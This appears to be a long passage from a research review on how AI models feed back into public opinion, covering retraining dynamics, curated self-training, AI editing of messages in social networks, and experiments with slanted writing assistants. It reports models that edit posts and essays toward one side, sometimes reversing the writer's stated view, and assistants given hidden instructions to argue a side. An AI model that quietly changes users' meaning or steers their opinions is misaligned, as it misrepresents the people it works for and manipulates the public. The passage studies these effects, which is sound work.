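Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks instead whether anything of the original reality survives repeated retraining when a model strongly influences its own data. He assumes that part of every outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time, but watch time also depends on the video's quality.

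If f* is the stable signal and f_t the model now in use, the average outcome is a·f* + c·f_t. The number a is the strength of the signal and c is the strength of the feedback. Hardt trains each new model to minimize the squared error plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction, a standard form of regularization. For each video, the best prediction under this rule is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

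$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + c f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives the point where retraining stops:

$$f_\delta = \frac{a}{1+\delta-c}\, f^*$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining gap to this point by c/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any start if |c| < 1 + δ. Developers normally use regularization to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Here it also damps the feedback, and a large enough penalty can make retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is.

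Suppose two videos have a quality worth 10 and 20 minutes, with a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, and the first model predicts 10 minutes for both. Without a penalty, the predictions for the first video rise to 20, 35 and 57.5 minutes with successive retraining and keep growing. With δ = 2, the predictions settle at 3.3 minutes for the first video and 6.7 for the second. Both are far from the videos' quality in minutes, but the second video's prediction is twice the first's, just as its quality is. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning the relative sizes of its parts, but not its absolute level. Relative sizes are enough to rank videos, but predicting opinion shares requires the absolute level.

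Hardt also shows that a platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size in each round instead of adding a penalty. Retraining then converges to the direction of the signal for any positive feedback, though slowly if the signal is weak. In his example, where clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, the ranking eventually follows quality. By his formula, a small initial error takes about 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size.

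These results assume that feedback is equally strong for every video. If it isn't, videos with stronger feedback end up with inflated predictions, and the final ranking may not match the stable signal. The results also extend to some curved responses. For example, with yes/no outcomes, the same recursion can apply to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the yes probability to the no probability), which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

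### An illustration with opinion shares

The recursion becomes simpler for opinions if the weights of the signal and the feedback add up to 1. The stable signal is then private opinion s, the share who would hold a view without the model's influence, and the strength of the feedback is the influence weight b. With no penalty, the rule is

$$\text{next share} = (1-b)\,s + b \times \text{model's share}$$

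In the earlier hypothetical example of car-free streets, private opinion had moved to s = 50%, but the model still answered yes 60% of the time. If b = 0.4, the next poll result is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54%. The developers fit each new model to the latest poll, so the next two results are 51.6% and 50.6%. The results approach 50%, the share the polls would have found without the model.

An assistant that gives each user one answer at random produces exactly this rule if both sides are equally easy to persuade. In the streets example, 20 supporters and 30 opponents out of 100 people hear the opposite case. If 40% of them adopt it, 8 supporters become opponents and 12 opponents become supporters, which brings support to 54%. Here b is the fraction of people who change sides after hearing the other answer, multiplied by the fraction of the public that uses the assistant.

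The influence weight determines how long the old majority lasts. The table starts with the same model at 60% and private opinion at 50%.

| Influence weight b | First poll | Second poll | Third poll | Polls until the share is within 1 point of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.0% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 58.0% | 56.4% | 55.1% | 11 |
| 0.95 | 59.5% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 45 |

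If developers retrained once a year with an influence weight of b = 0.95, measured opinion would keep showing a majority for decades after it had disappeared from private opinion, which would be hard to distinguish from lock-in. If private opinion keeps rising by one point per round, measured opinion eventually trails it by b/(1 − b) points, which is 0.7 points for b = 0.4 and 9 points for b = 0.9.

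Under this rule, a matched model delays changes of opinion without biasing where they end. This result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that private opinion is independent of the model. The rule has people start each round from the same private views, regardless of earlier conversations. If they instead keep whatever view they held at the last poll, the first poll still finds 54%, but 54% is now also the new private opinion. A model fitted to that poll already matches private opinion, so the share stays at 54% from then on. The basic theory of Perdomo and colleagues makes a similar assumption, that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. People do sometimes keep the views they form with a chatbot, as in the small experiment where shifts in moral judgment were larger after two weeks.

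Where opinion settles also depends on whether the two sides are equally persuasive. If half of the opponents who hear the case in favor change sides, but only 30% of the supporters who hear the case against do, opinion settles at 58.3% even when private opinion is 50% and the first model matches it perfectly. This shift may be justified, because one side may have the better argument. But the model presents that side's case again in every round, so an argument that was merely catchier would benefit in the same way.

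The model must also reproduce the measured shares accurately. Suppose private opinion is 55% yes and b is 0.4, but sharpening puts the model's share 1.5 times as far from an even split as the public's. Public opinion then settles at 57.5%, and the model answers yes 61% of the time. Regularization can also introduce error. With private opinion at 50%, applying Hardt's penalty directly to the share with δ = 0.5 would lower the model's share to 27% and the public's to 41%, because the penalty pulls every prediction toward zero, the share at which nobody agrees. Retraining converges without the penalty anyway, since b is below 1.

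The linear form of the rule matters less, at least for moderate majorities. Applying the same weights to log-odds gives 54.0%, 51.6% and 50.6%, which match the linear rule's figures to one decimal place. Giving each question its own influence weight wouldn't change the endpoints either, only how fast each share returns to its own private opinion. But a response that becomes very steep near 50%, as with the voters who follow the majority, can create several stable points, and where opinion ends up then depends on the starting model.

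Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models trained on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model. If human text from a fixed source makes up a quarter of the data in every round, the first model's influence falls to a tenth in about eight rounds. The influence falls much more slowly when developers keep all the old data and add to them, as they often do. With the same proportion of human text in each new batch, it eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. Reducing it to a tenth of its current level then takes about 10,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. The calculation assumes that the human text is reference data, meaning that it does not depend on the model, which excludes text by people who have adopted the model's opinions.

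### Estimating the influence from two rounds of retraining

Hardt's recursion also gives developers a way to measure the feedback. Subtracting one round from the next removes the stable signal, because it is the same in both. Any remaining change must come from the model's influence. For one question without regularization, the influence weight is

$$b = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{m_1 - m_0}$$

where m_0, m_1 and m_2 are the shares given by three successive models. In the illustration these are 60%, 54% and 51.6%, so b = −2.4/−6 = 0.4. Private opinion follows from the same numbers, since (54 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 50. The developers don't have to wait for retraining to converge, and they never have to observe people who don't use the model. With regularization, they multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get the strength of the feedback.

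The method works only if private opinion stays constant while the developers collect the data. Suppose it rises from 50% to 53% before the second poll. That poll finds 53.4% instead of 51.6%, and the formula gives b = 0.1, a quarter of the true value. Hardt notes that when the signal or the feedback changes over time, this ratio no longer isolates the feedback. Unfortunately, times of changing opinion are also when people would most want to know whether a model is holding the change back.

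Survey error also complicates the estimate. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than the 2.4-point change the poll needs to detect. Hardt's general formula combines the changes across all the model's predictions, so developers could pool thousands of questions and average out much of the error. But they would have to assume that the influence weight is similar for all the questions, and people are probably easier to sway on trade policy than on abortion.

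### A perfect match can hide the influence

Some forecasters judge success by calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that calibrated forecasts are always possible, even if people react to them. The forecasts can also be calibrated separately within many groups of people. Unlike the theorem of the 1950s, this result holds even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in people's reactions, and it comes with a practical procedure for finding the forecasts.

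The procedure makes forecasts in sequence and records its errors. In each round, it looks for a number at which the errors of similar past forecasts cancel out, giving more weight to more similar cases. If past outcomes were on balance higher than forecast whichever number it tries, it forecasts 100%, and if they were lower, it forecasts 0%. The finished predictor uses the forecasting rule from a randomly chosen earlier round. This random choice makes a calibrated result possible when no single forecast would come true.

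Perdomo then shows that calibration can be worth little. He imagines an event whose true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Every forecast is therefore wrong by one point. But a forecaster can announce 50% half of the time, which makes the probability 51%, and a number just above 50% the other half, which makes it just over 49%. The forecasts and outcomes then both average about 50%, and the forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together.

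These forecasts are still useless for telling when the event will happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, and no other way of forecasting this event does noticeably worse. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100% would do equally well. The calibrated forecasts keep the event as uncertain as possible, and the resulting data give the forecaster no reason to change them.

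For opinions, the forecast with the lowest error is not obviously the best one, because it would achieve that low error by making the public almost unanimous. More importantly, Perdomo points out that someone who saw only the data from this construction might conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence, when the forecasts had almost completely determined the outcomes.

A close match between a model and a poll taken after its release is therefore no evidence that the model left opinion unchanged. In the linear illustration, the model ends up matching the public perfectly whether b is 0 or 0.9. If b were 1, people would adopt the model's shares, and any model would match the next poll. For example, if a model answered yes 30% of the time, 30% of the public would answer yes in the next poll. To detect the influence, researchers have to change the model's answers or withhold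 the model from some people and see whether opinion differs.

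## Mathematical models of people and language models changing together

The linear rule for opinion shares treats private opinion as a number that the language model can't affect. It also leaves out how people choose among a model's answers and how they talk to one another. Other mathematical models add these features. In some, users pick the outputs that train the next version, and their tastes either stay fixed or drift toward what they are shown. In another, an AI system edits the messages that people send each other. None of them includes an AI system trained on surveys, so they describe feedback through ratings and new text better than feedback through polls.

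### When users choose what the model learns from

The image generator Midjourney offers several images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains the enlarged images, so a later model that trains on it learns from people's choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this process into a mathematical model. Each round has three steps:

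1. The current model produces K candidate outputs.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e^{r(x)}, where the reward r(x) measures how much users like it.
3. Developers train the next version to reproduce the picked outputs.

All users have the same tastes, and these never change. If p_t(x) is the probability that version t produces x, the next version's probability is

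$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

The factor H_t(x) is above 1 if users pick x more often than a typical output and below 1 if they pick it less often. With a very large number of candidates, it equals e^{r(x)} divided by the average of e^{r(x)} over all the model's outputs.

A small advantage grows under this rule. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 40% of the time, and users always choose between two of its answers. When one answer is yes and the other is no, users pick the yes 55% of the time. After one round of retraining, the model answers yes 42.4% of the time, and after about 26 rounds it passes 90%.

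Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^{r(x)} rises in every round by an amount at least proportional to its variance, so it can stop rising only when users like all the remaining outputs equally. The outputs users like most keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all other outputs disappear. This happens even if the developers never measure what users like. With many candidates, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as a standard form of training on human feedback, in which a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. That penalty weakens in proportion to 1/t.

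Adding real data in every round prevents the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average reward still ends up above its starting level, but the model stays within a limited distance of the data. In the yes/no example, if a quarter of each training set consists of the original answers, 40% of which are yes, the model's share of yes answers settles at 47.5%.

The most important assumption here is that everyone has the same tastes, which is rarely true of contested questions. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two groups whose tastes are fixed but conflict. The first group makes a fraction q of the picks and the second makes 1 − q. Each group has its own set of favorite answers, and the sets don't overlap.

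Both sets can now survive without any real data. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, members of the first group can almost always find one of their favorites, however rare these have become. If this group makes 60% of the picks, its favorites make up about 60% of the next training set, even if they were only 20% of the last model's answers. Retraining therefore raises their share whenever it falls below 60%.

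The share is exactly q only if neither group ever helps the other group's favorites. Falahati and colleagues call such help leakage. The leakage κ₁ is an upper limit on the weight that the first group gives to the second group's favorites, relative to the weight it gives its own, and κ₂ is the same limit for the second group. If the share of the first group's favorites settles at a value a, then

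$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With q = 0.6 and leakage of 0.1 in both directions, the lower bound is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. The minority's favorites keep the remaining 33% to 44%. Neither group's favorites can disappear if q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂.

Within these bounds, leakage tends to favor the majority. In the simplest case, where a group likes all the answers in a set equally and leakage is exactly 0.1 in both directions, the majority's share settles at 62%. With leakage of 0.5, it settles at 80%, because minority users who mostly see the majority's answers often pick one of them. This form of sharpening can occur without any mistake by the developers.

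With no leakage, the retrained model gives each answer as often as its users choose it, so it becomes a matched model without anyone running a survey. However, q counts picks rather than people, so someone who uses the model ten times a day has ten times as much influence as someone who uses it once a day.

The bounds also depend on users seeing many candidates. Falahati and colleagues show that the resulting error shrinks as that number grows, but real users may see only a few. The table gives the final share of the majority's favorites when the majority makes 60% of the picks and there is no leakage.

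| Candidates per pick | Final share of the majority's favorites |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 60% |

Users can pick a rare answer only if it appears among the candidates. If the model produces it with a small probability e, it appears in about K × e of the sets of K candidates that users see. Minority users make a fraction 1 − q of the picks, so the answer's share in the next round is about K(1 − q)e. That share grows only if K(1 − q) is greater than 1, meaning that the minority makes more than one pick in K. A group that makes less than a quarter of the picks will therefore eventually lose its favorites when users choose from four images, and any minority will when they choose from two.

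Falahati and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. They retrained an image generator on images chosen by simulated users, who each preferred one class. They measured variety by entropy, which here is 0 if all the images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. Entropy was 0.03 when all users preferred the same class, 1.10 when two equal groups preferred different classes, and 1.69 with five such groups.

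With unequal groups, the model preserved much less diversity than the theory suggests. When one group made 40% of the picks, entropy was 0.79. At 30%, it was only 0.04, which means that a single class made up more than 96% of the images and those the minority preferred had almost disappeared. Preserving a 30–70 split would have kept entropy at 0.61 or higher.

The two groups also have to disagree strongly enough. In a simpler test with points on a plane, the model kept both groups' favorites if they were far apart but moved to a compromise if they were closer than about two units. When the researchers retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for users who preferred one of two text lengths, its output was also more varied when the lengths differed more.

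The theory rules out compromises by assuming that every answer outside the two sets of favorites loses share in each round, but that assumption can fail on real questions. With many candidates and no leakage, a rare compromise gains share if each group weights it more than half as heavily as its own favorites. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) studied diverse but fixed tastes, with real data mixed in, in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They found conditions under which retraining is stable and others under which it isn't.

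### When tastes drift toward the model's output

People's tastes may also change because of what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added this possibility but returned to a single set of tastes for the whole population. It describes each output x by a list of features φ(x), such as topic or tone. The tastes w are weights on these features, and the reward is the weighted sum w·φ(x).

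A round begins with users picking outputs. The chance of picking x is proportional to e^{τ w·φ(x)}, where a larger τ means that users follow their tastes more strictly. Developers then train the next version on a mixture in which a fraction η consists of picked outputs and the rest is reference data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{ref}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Finally, tastes move part of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

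$$w_{t+1} = (1-d)\,w_t + d\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$$

The drift rate d is the fraction of the distance that tastes move in one round. If d were 0, tastes would be fixed, as in the model by Ferbach and colleagues.

Without reference data, the process can end with the model giving any single answer. Once the model gives only that answer and users like it best, neither changes further. An early lead can decide which answer wins, even if nobody learns anything about the question. For example, suppose there are two answers, yes and no, with no features in common. Users choose from many candidates with τ = 1, and after each round their tastes fully match the model's latest mix (d = 1). If the model and the users both start at 55% yes, the model's share of yes answers rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 73%, 81%, 89% and then 95%. If they start at 45% yes, it falls to 5% over the same seven rounds.

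Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", but their proof covers only large leads. If the answers have no features in common, the proof applies only when the leading answer already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and tastes are already close to it. For smaller leads, the evidence comes from examples and simulations.

Enough reference data changes the result completely. The model and the tastes then approach a single end state, wherever they start. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

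$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$$

where L_p and L_w limit how much the picks can change when the model or the tastes change. Both limits grow very quickly with τ. Even for users who pick almost at random, the proof requires more than five-sixths of the training data to be reference data. For τ = 1, it requires about 99.7%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much less may be enough in practice.

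Because this mathematical model has a single end state, accidental early leads don't affect where people end up, but neither do their original tastes. Users eventually like whatever the language model produces, which depends on the reference data. The developers' choice of that data therefore determines where the public ends up, whereas private opinion did so under the linear rule for opinion shares. A dataset of old opinions would keep both the language model and its users close to those opinions.

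#### Tests with images and news

Wei and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 images. In each round, their model generated 10,000 images, a formula simulating users' choices picked 5,000 of them, and the researchers retrained the model on those. When the simulated users initially liked only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially liked only cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images in every round, both runs stayed close to an equal mix of the ten classes. With half real images, the share of airplanes settled at around 50%.

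The researchers repeated the test with GPT-2 and news stories on four topics. Without reference data, a taste for either sports or science and technology raised that topic's share of stories above 90% in ten rounds. Reference data again limited the change, though less precisely. Even when GPT-2 trained only on an equal mix of topics, it didn't produce them equally often.

These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The experiments used τ = 5, for which the proof would allow only about one picked output in ten billion. More importantly, the main experiments used a drift rate of 0.01, so tastes could move at most 18% of the way toward the model's output in 20 rounds. The takeover by airplanes was therefore mostly the collapse that Ferbach and colleagues had already shown for fixed tastes. When Wei and colleagues raised the drift rate to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly because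 users' tastes first moved toward the varied images the model was still producing.

#### Choosing the reference data

Wei and colleagues also developed a method for protecting particular kinds of output at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer wants at least 10% of a model's answers to express a minority view. The method is designed for the worst case, in which none of the outputs that users pick express that view. If half the training data are reference data, the view must therefore make up 20% of the reference data. The method repeats this calculation for many mixtures of reference data and user-picked outputs, finds the lowest-cost reference data that meet the requirement for each, and selects the mixture with the lowest overall cost.

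In the image test, the researchers wanted to keep four costly classes at 8% or more each. Their method used one-third reference data, and the four classes ended at between 8.4% and 11.3%. An equal mix of real images also met the target when it made up 80% of the training data, but it cost about 50% more. At half of the data, it cost slightly less than the method's mix but missed the target for all four classes. With text, the method narrowly missed its target of 15% world news. The model produced 14%, even after the researchers had adjusted the method for GPT-2's errors.

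For opinions, this kind of guarantee conflicts with matching. If 10% of the public holds a view, reference data in which 20% express it are not an accurate sample. The developer also has to decide in advance which views to protect, so a view nobody has thought of yet gets no protection.

### Diverse tastes that also drift

Falahati and colleagues found that variety can last without reference data, while Wei and colleagues found that it disappears. The results differ mainly because of the number of tastes. With two groups, users who want the rarer answer keep picking it, which brings it back, whereas nobody has a reason to favor it when everyone shares one taste. Variety disappears even when that shared taste is fixed. Drift in tastes changes which answer wins, because tastes can shift toward whichever answer is more common in the model's early output.

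Real populations have diverse tastes that can also drift. Wei and colleagues wrote down equations for a population in which each group has its own tastes and drift rate but all groups use the same model. They left the analysis for future work, and nobody seems to have published one yet.

The equations suggest that if the groups drifted at the same rate, the difference between their tastes would shrink by the fraction d in each round, whatever the model produced, because both groups would move toward the same average output. If d is 0.01, the difference halves in 69 rounds. As the population comes to resemble one with a single taste, the mechanism that protected the minority's favorites weakens. A lasting mixture would probably require some people whose tastes don't drift, or who keep returning to their original views.

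Models also train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two such models and finds that more curation by users can leave a model further from what its users want, although it always helps a model that is isolated. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to whole networks and finds that sharing outputs reduces the differences between models. If developers matched separate models to different countries, shared training text could therefore make the models more alike even if the countries' opinions stayed different.

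### When an AI edits what people say to each other

An AI system can also affect people who never ask it anything, by rewriting the messages they read. LinkedIn, for example, offered to improve its users' posts for more than two years before ending the feature in 2026. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how such editing changes the opinions expressed in text and then calculates how those changes could spread.

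The researchers tested nine language models from five families on 13 contested topics. The models either improved existing social media posts or drafted new ones from short arguments, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). In the main analysis, they kept only the edits that stayed on the original side of the question, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

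Even these edits usually moved opinions in a consistent direction. Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved the posts it improved toward support on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward opposition. The other models generally had similar biases. A model's editing bias correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. On atheism, the models expressed support when asked but tended to edit posts toward opposition. A survey of a model's answers could therefore miss its influence as an editor.

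Some edits reversed the opinion altogether. The table shows how often this happened for five of the models when they improved posts.

| Model | Feminism: against → in favor | Feminism: in favor → against | Atheism: against → in favor | Atheism: in favor → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 60.8% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
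| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 18.8% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

In one case, a user sarcastically called cracking ice alarming and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote the post as a sincere warning with a hashtag supporting climate action. Some of the measured reversals may be errors by the classifiers, which correctly judged only about 82% of the human posts on feminism. A classifier might also mistake a more polite tone for support.

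#### How the bias spreads through a network

To calculate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model of opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person repeatedly averages their starting opinion with the opinions of the people they listen to. The new version adds an AI system that edits those opinions on the way:

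$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at time t, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Stubbornness λ_i is the weight person i gives to their starting opinion, and W_ij is the share of the remaining weight that goes to person j. The function f gives the opinion others see after the edit. If f changes nothing, this is the original Friedkin–Johnsen model, and the opinions it settles at correspond to private opinion.

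The mathematics is simplest for an editor that moves every message part of the way toward a fixed neutral point ν:

$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

The retention m is the fraction of an opinion's distance from the neutral point ν that remains after the edit. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, the editor changes an opinion of 0.4 to 0.46. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the editor to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

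Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in networks where language models talk only to each other. The models' opinions moved toward a point that depended on the model and the topic. Including this pull in the equations reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. Because the networks contained no people, the result supports a neutral point in the models but not the assumptions about how people respond.

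In a human network, an edited message affects its readers, whose own messages the AI then edits in turn. The final shift can therefore be larger than the change from editing everyone's starting opinion once, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. If everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much attention in total as they give, the final shift in the average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

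$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

For stubbornness of 0.3 and retention of 0.8, this factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. If the average starting opinion is 0.4 and the neutral point is 0.7, the one-off bias is 0.06 and the final shift is about 0.095, so the average opinion settles just below 0.5. The factor is above 1 whenever m(1 − λ) exceeds λ, so very stubborn people reduce the bias instead of amplifying it.

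Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, using the biases they had measured for gemma-3-12b-it. They compared a population in which 60% of users let the AI edit their posts with one in which nobody did. The average opinion shifted in the direction of the bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The effect was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

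The figure of 8.9 depends heavily on how easily people change their minds. In the linear version, the factor is below (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their starting opinion, so it can reach 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or less. The simulations assume that people respond to edited posts as the equation describes. The researchers measured bias in text and calculated its effect on opinion, and they suggest a large study of real users as the next step.

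Companies can change such a bias through the instructions they give a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 posts on abortion from 2016 to test a feature on X in which the company's chatbot, Grok, explains users' posts. Grok supported the position of pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. The researchers traced the difference to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

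#### An illustration with an editor centered on the average

Tsirtsis and colleagues model an editor that stays fixed while opinions change. They mention that Jiduan Wu, Rediet Abebe and Celestine Mendler-Dünner extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model so that developers retrain the AI on the opinions it has influenced. A hypothetical example shows why matching an editor to the population's average would not make it harmless.

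Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group starts at 0.75 and everyone in the second at 0.25, and people listen only to their own group. Without an editor, both groups stay where they are. Now an AI edits every message with a retention of 0.8 and a neutral point of 0.5, the population's average. With stubbornness of 0.3, the first group settles where

$$x = 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7\,(0.8x + 0.2 \times 0.5)$$

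The solution is about 0.67, and the same calculation for the second group gives about 0.33. The average is still 0.5, but the distance between the groups has fallen from 0.50 to 0.34. Opinion has homogenized even though neither group has heard from the other.

A developer who checked only the average would find no bias. A yes/no poll would also give the same result as before, because everyone in the first group is still above 0.5 and everyone in the second is still below it. Retraining wouldn't correct the effect, because an editor fitted to the new average would have the same neutral point.

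How far the groups converge depends on whether their starting opinions stay fixed. If they do, the groups stop at 0.67 and 0.33. If each group's new position instead becomes its starting opinion for the next round, the groups move to 0.62 and 0.38, then 0.58 and 0.42, and eventually meet at 0.5.

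## Experiments on whether AI assistance and reported majorities change people's views

How strongly a matched model feeds back into public opinion depends on how easily people change their minds. The linear rule represents this as the influence weight b, and the network model represents it as stubbornness. Neither model determines these values, but experiments can give rough estimates. Researchers have randomly assigned people to use slanted writing assistants, talk to persuasive chatbots or see different poll figures, and then compared their opinions.

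### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show that a writing assistant can change its users' opinions as well as their text. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Two other groups saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society in one of these groups and bad for society in the other.

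People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey at the end of the session, 45% of people with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

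Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the quickest writers' posts followed the assistant most closely. But posts that took four to six minutes also leaned toward the assistant's side, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Only 30% of participants noticed the slant when the suggestions opposed their view, and only 10% when the suggestions supported it.

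Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their original opinions only at the end, so they couldn't reliably track how individuals changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University then ran two more experiments with Jakesch and others, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant.

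People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes also shifted.

For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who received them moved toward the positions the suggestions favored, while the control group's views did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may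 subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The experiments measured only short-term effects and weren't designed to explain why they occurred. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from their own text. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. None of these explanations depends on why the assistant favors a view, so they would apply equally to a matched assistant that gives each user one side of the question.

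Some warnings do seem to work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that tried to correct people's misconceptions was less persuasive when researchers had told participants that it was biased toward the party they opposed. The effect was strong on four topics and close to zero on two others. Such distrust would offer little protection against a matched model, because its developers could truthfully say that it reflects the whole public.

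### Essays that no longer say what their writers think

An assistant can also distort the record of people's opinions without changing the opinions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to have access to a chatbot running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked, and 45 to write without AI. About half of those with access had the chatbot write a large part of the essay. The rest used it for information or advice, or not at all.

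The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group, a relative increase equivalent to, for example, a rise from 30% to about 51%. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was. Essays by light users of the chatbot resembled those by people without it.

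The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, which weakens the comparison. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them. The researchers also relied on another language model to judge which side each essay took.

The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They measured how much each revision changed the essay's meaning, using numerical representations of the texts.

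The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar or make as few edits as possible. The models' changes homogenized the content and, on this topic, tended to favor self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. A Claude Haiku model, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

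Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar one-sided bias in AI-edited social media posts. Such edits affect the feedback loop even if the writers never change their minds. A developer who trains a model on the edited essays will treat the new positions as human opinion. If many essays have become neutral, both sides will appear to have lost supporters.

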